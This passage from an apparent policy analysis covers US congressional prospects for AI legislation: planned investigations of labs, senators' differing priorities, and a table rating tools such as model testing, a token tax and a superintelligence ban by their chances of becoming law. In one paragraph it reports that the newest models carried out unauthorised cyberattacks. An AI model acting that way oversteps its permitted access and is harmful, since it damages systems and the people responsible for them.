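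Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and make lab executives testify under oath, as Representative Greg Casar has proposed. WilmerHale expects them to examine the Commerce Department's export decisions, the Pentagon's relationships with the labs, and how companies test their models. The chairs could also try to obtain the evidence behind the Claude Fable 5 shutdown and the unpublished rules for reviewing models, although the administration would probably resist.

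### What the new majority wants

Democrats have promised a lot of AI legislation but do not agree on a plan. Chuck Schumer, whom AsiaOne names as the likely Senate majority leader, prioritises protecting households from data centres' energy costs. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and the law to make clear when companies are liable for harm their AI causes. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police the industry. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, wants rules that also encourage innovation.

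Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator John Hickenlooper is more cautious, but in a letter to Senators Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asks them to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work. He also proposes a special Senate committee on AI. The idea of banning some kinds of AI research has therefore spread beyond the Democratic Party's left.

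In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). AI also has to compete with the cost of living and health care, which come first in House Democrats' plan for their first 100 days. The newest models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), and these recent accidents may keep AI near the top of the list.

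### Which tools have the most support?

| Tool | Main supporters | Main obstacle | Chance of becoming law by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on data centres' energy costs | Schumer, many local voters | Developers, a possible veto | Fair |
| Independent testing of models | Hawley, Blumenthal, Trahan, Obernolte | Trump, the dispute over state laws | Fair, especially in a larger bill |
| Reports on AI layoffs | Senators Warner and Hawley | Employers, a possible veto | Fair |
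| Government stakes in labs | Trump (voluntary), Sanders (compulsory) | They want very different deals | Low for a compulsory stake, better for a small voluntary one |
| Token tax | Casar, Senator Schatz | A veto | Low |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar, some lab employees | A veto, fear of recession, competition with China | Very low without a disaster |
| Nationalisation of a lab | A few writers and campaigners | Cost, distrust of government control | Very low without a disaster |

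These rough judgements depend less on how popular a tool is than on whether enough Republicans would join Democrats or Trump would sign the bill. For example, Democrats could pass the token tax without any Republican votes, but Trump may well veto a bill that only Democrats support.

Testing has the broadest support because people can back it for different reasons. People who fear superintelligence and people who worry about Chinese hackers both want to know what a model can do. Labs can accept tests more easily than a ban, especially if their rivals have to take them too. But supporters may stop agreeing when they have to decide what happens if a model fails. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that cooperated with testing could still release a model that failed.

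A serious accident could change these prospects quickly. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people expect. Solender notes that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In a crisis, lawmakers would probably start with bills they had already written, including several on testing and emergency shutdowns. But Congress has hardly begun to work out who would run a licensing system or how it would end a pause.
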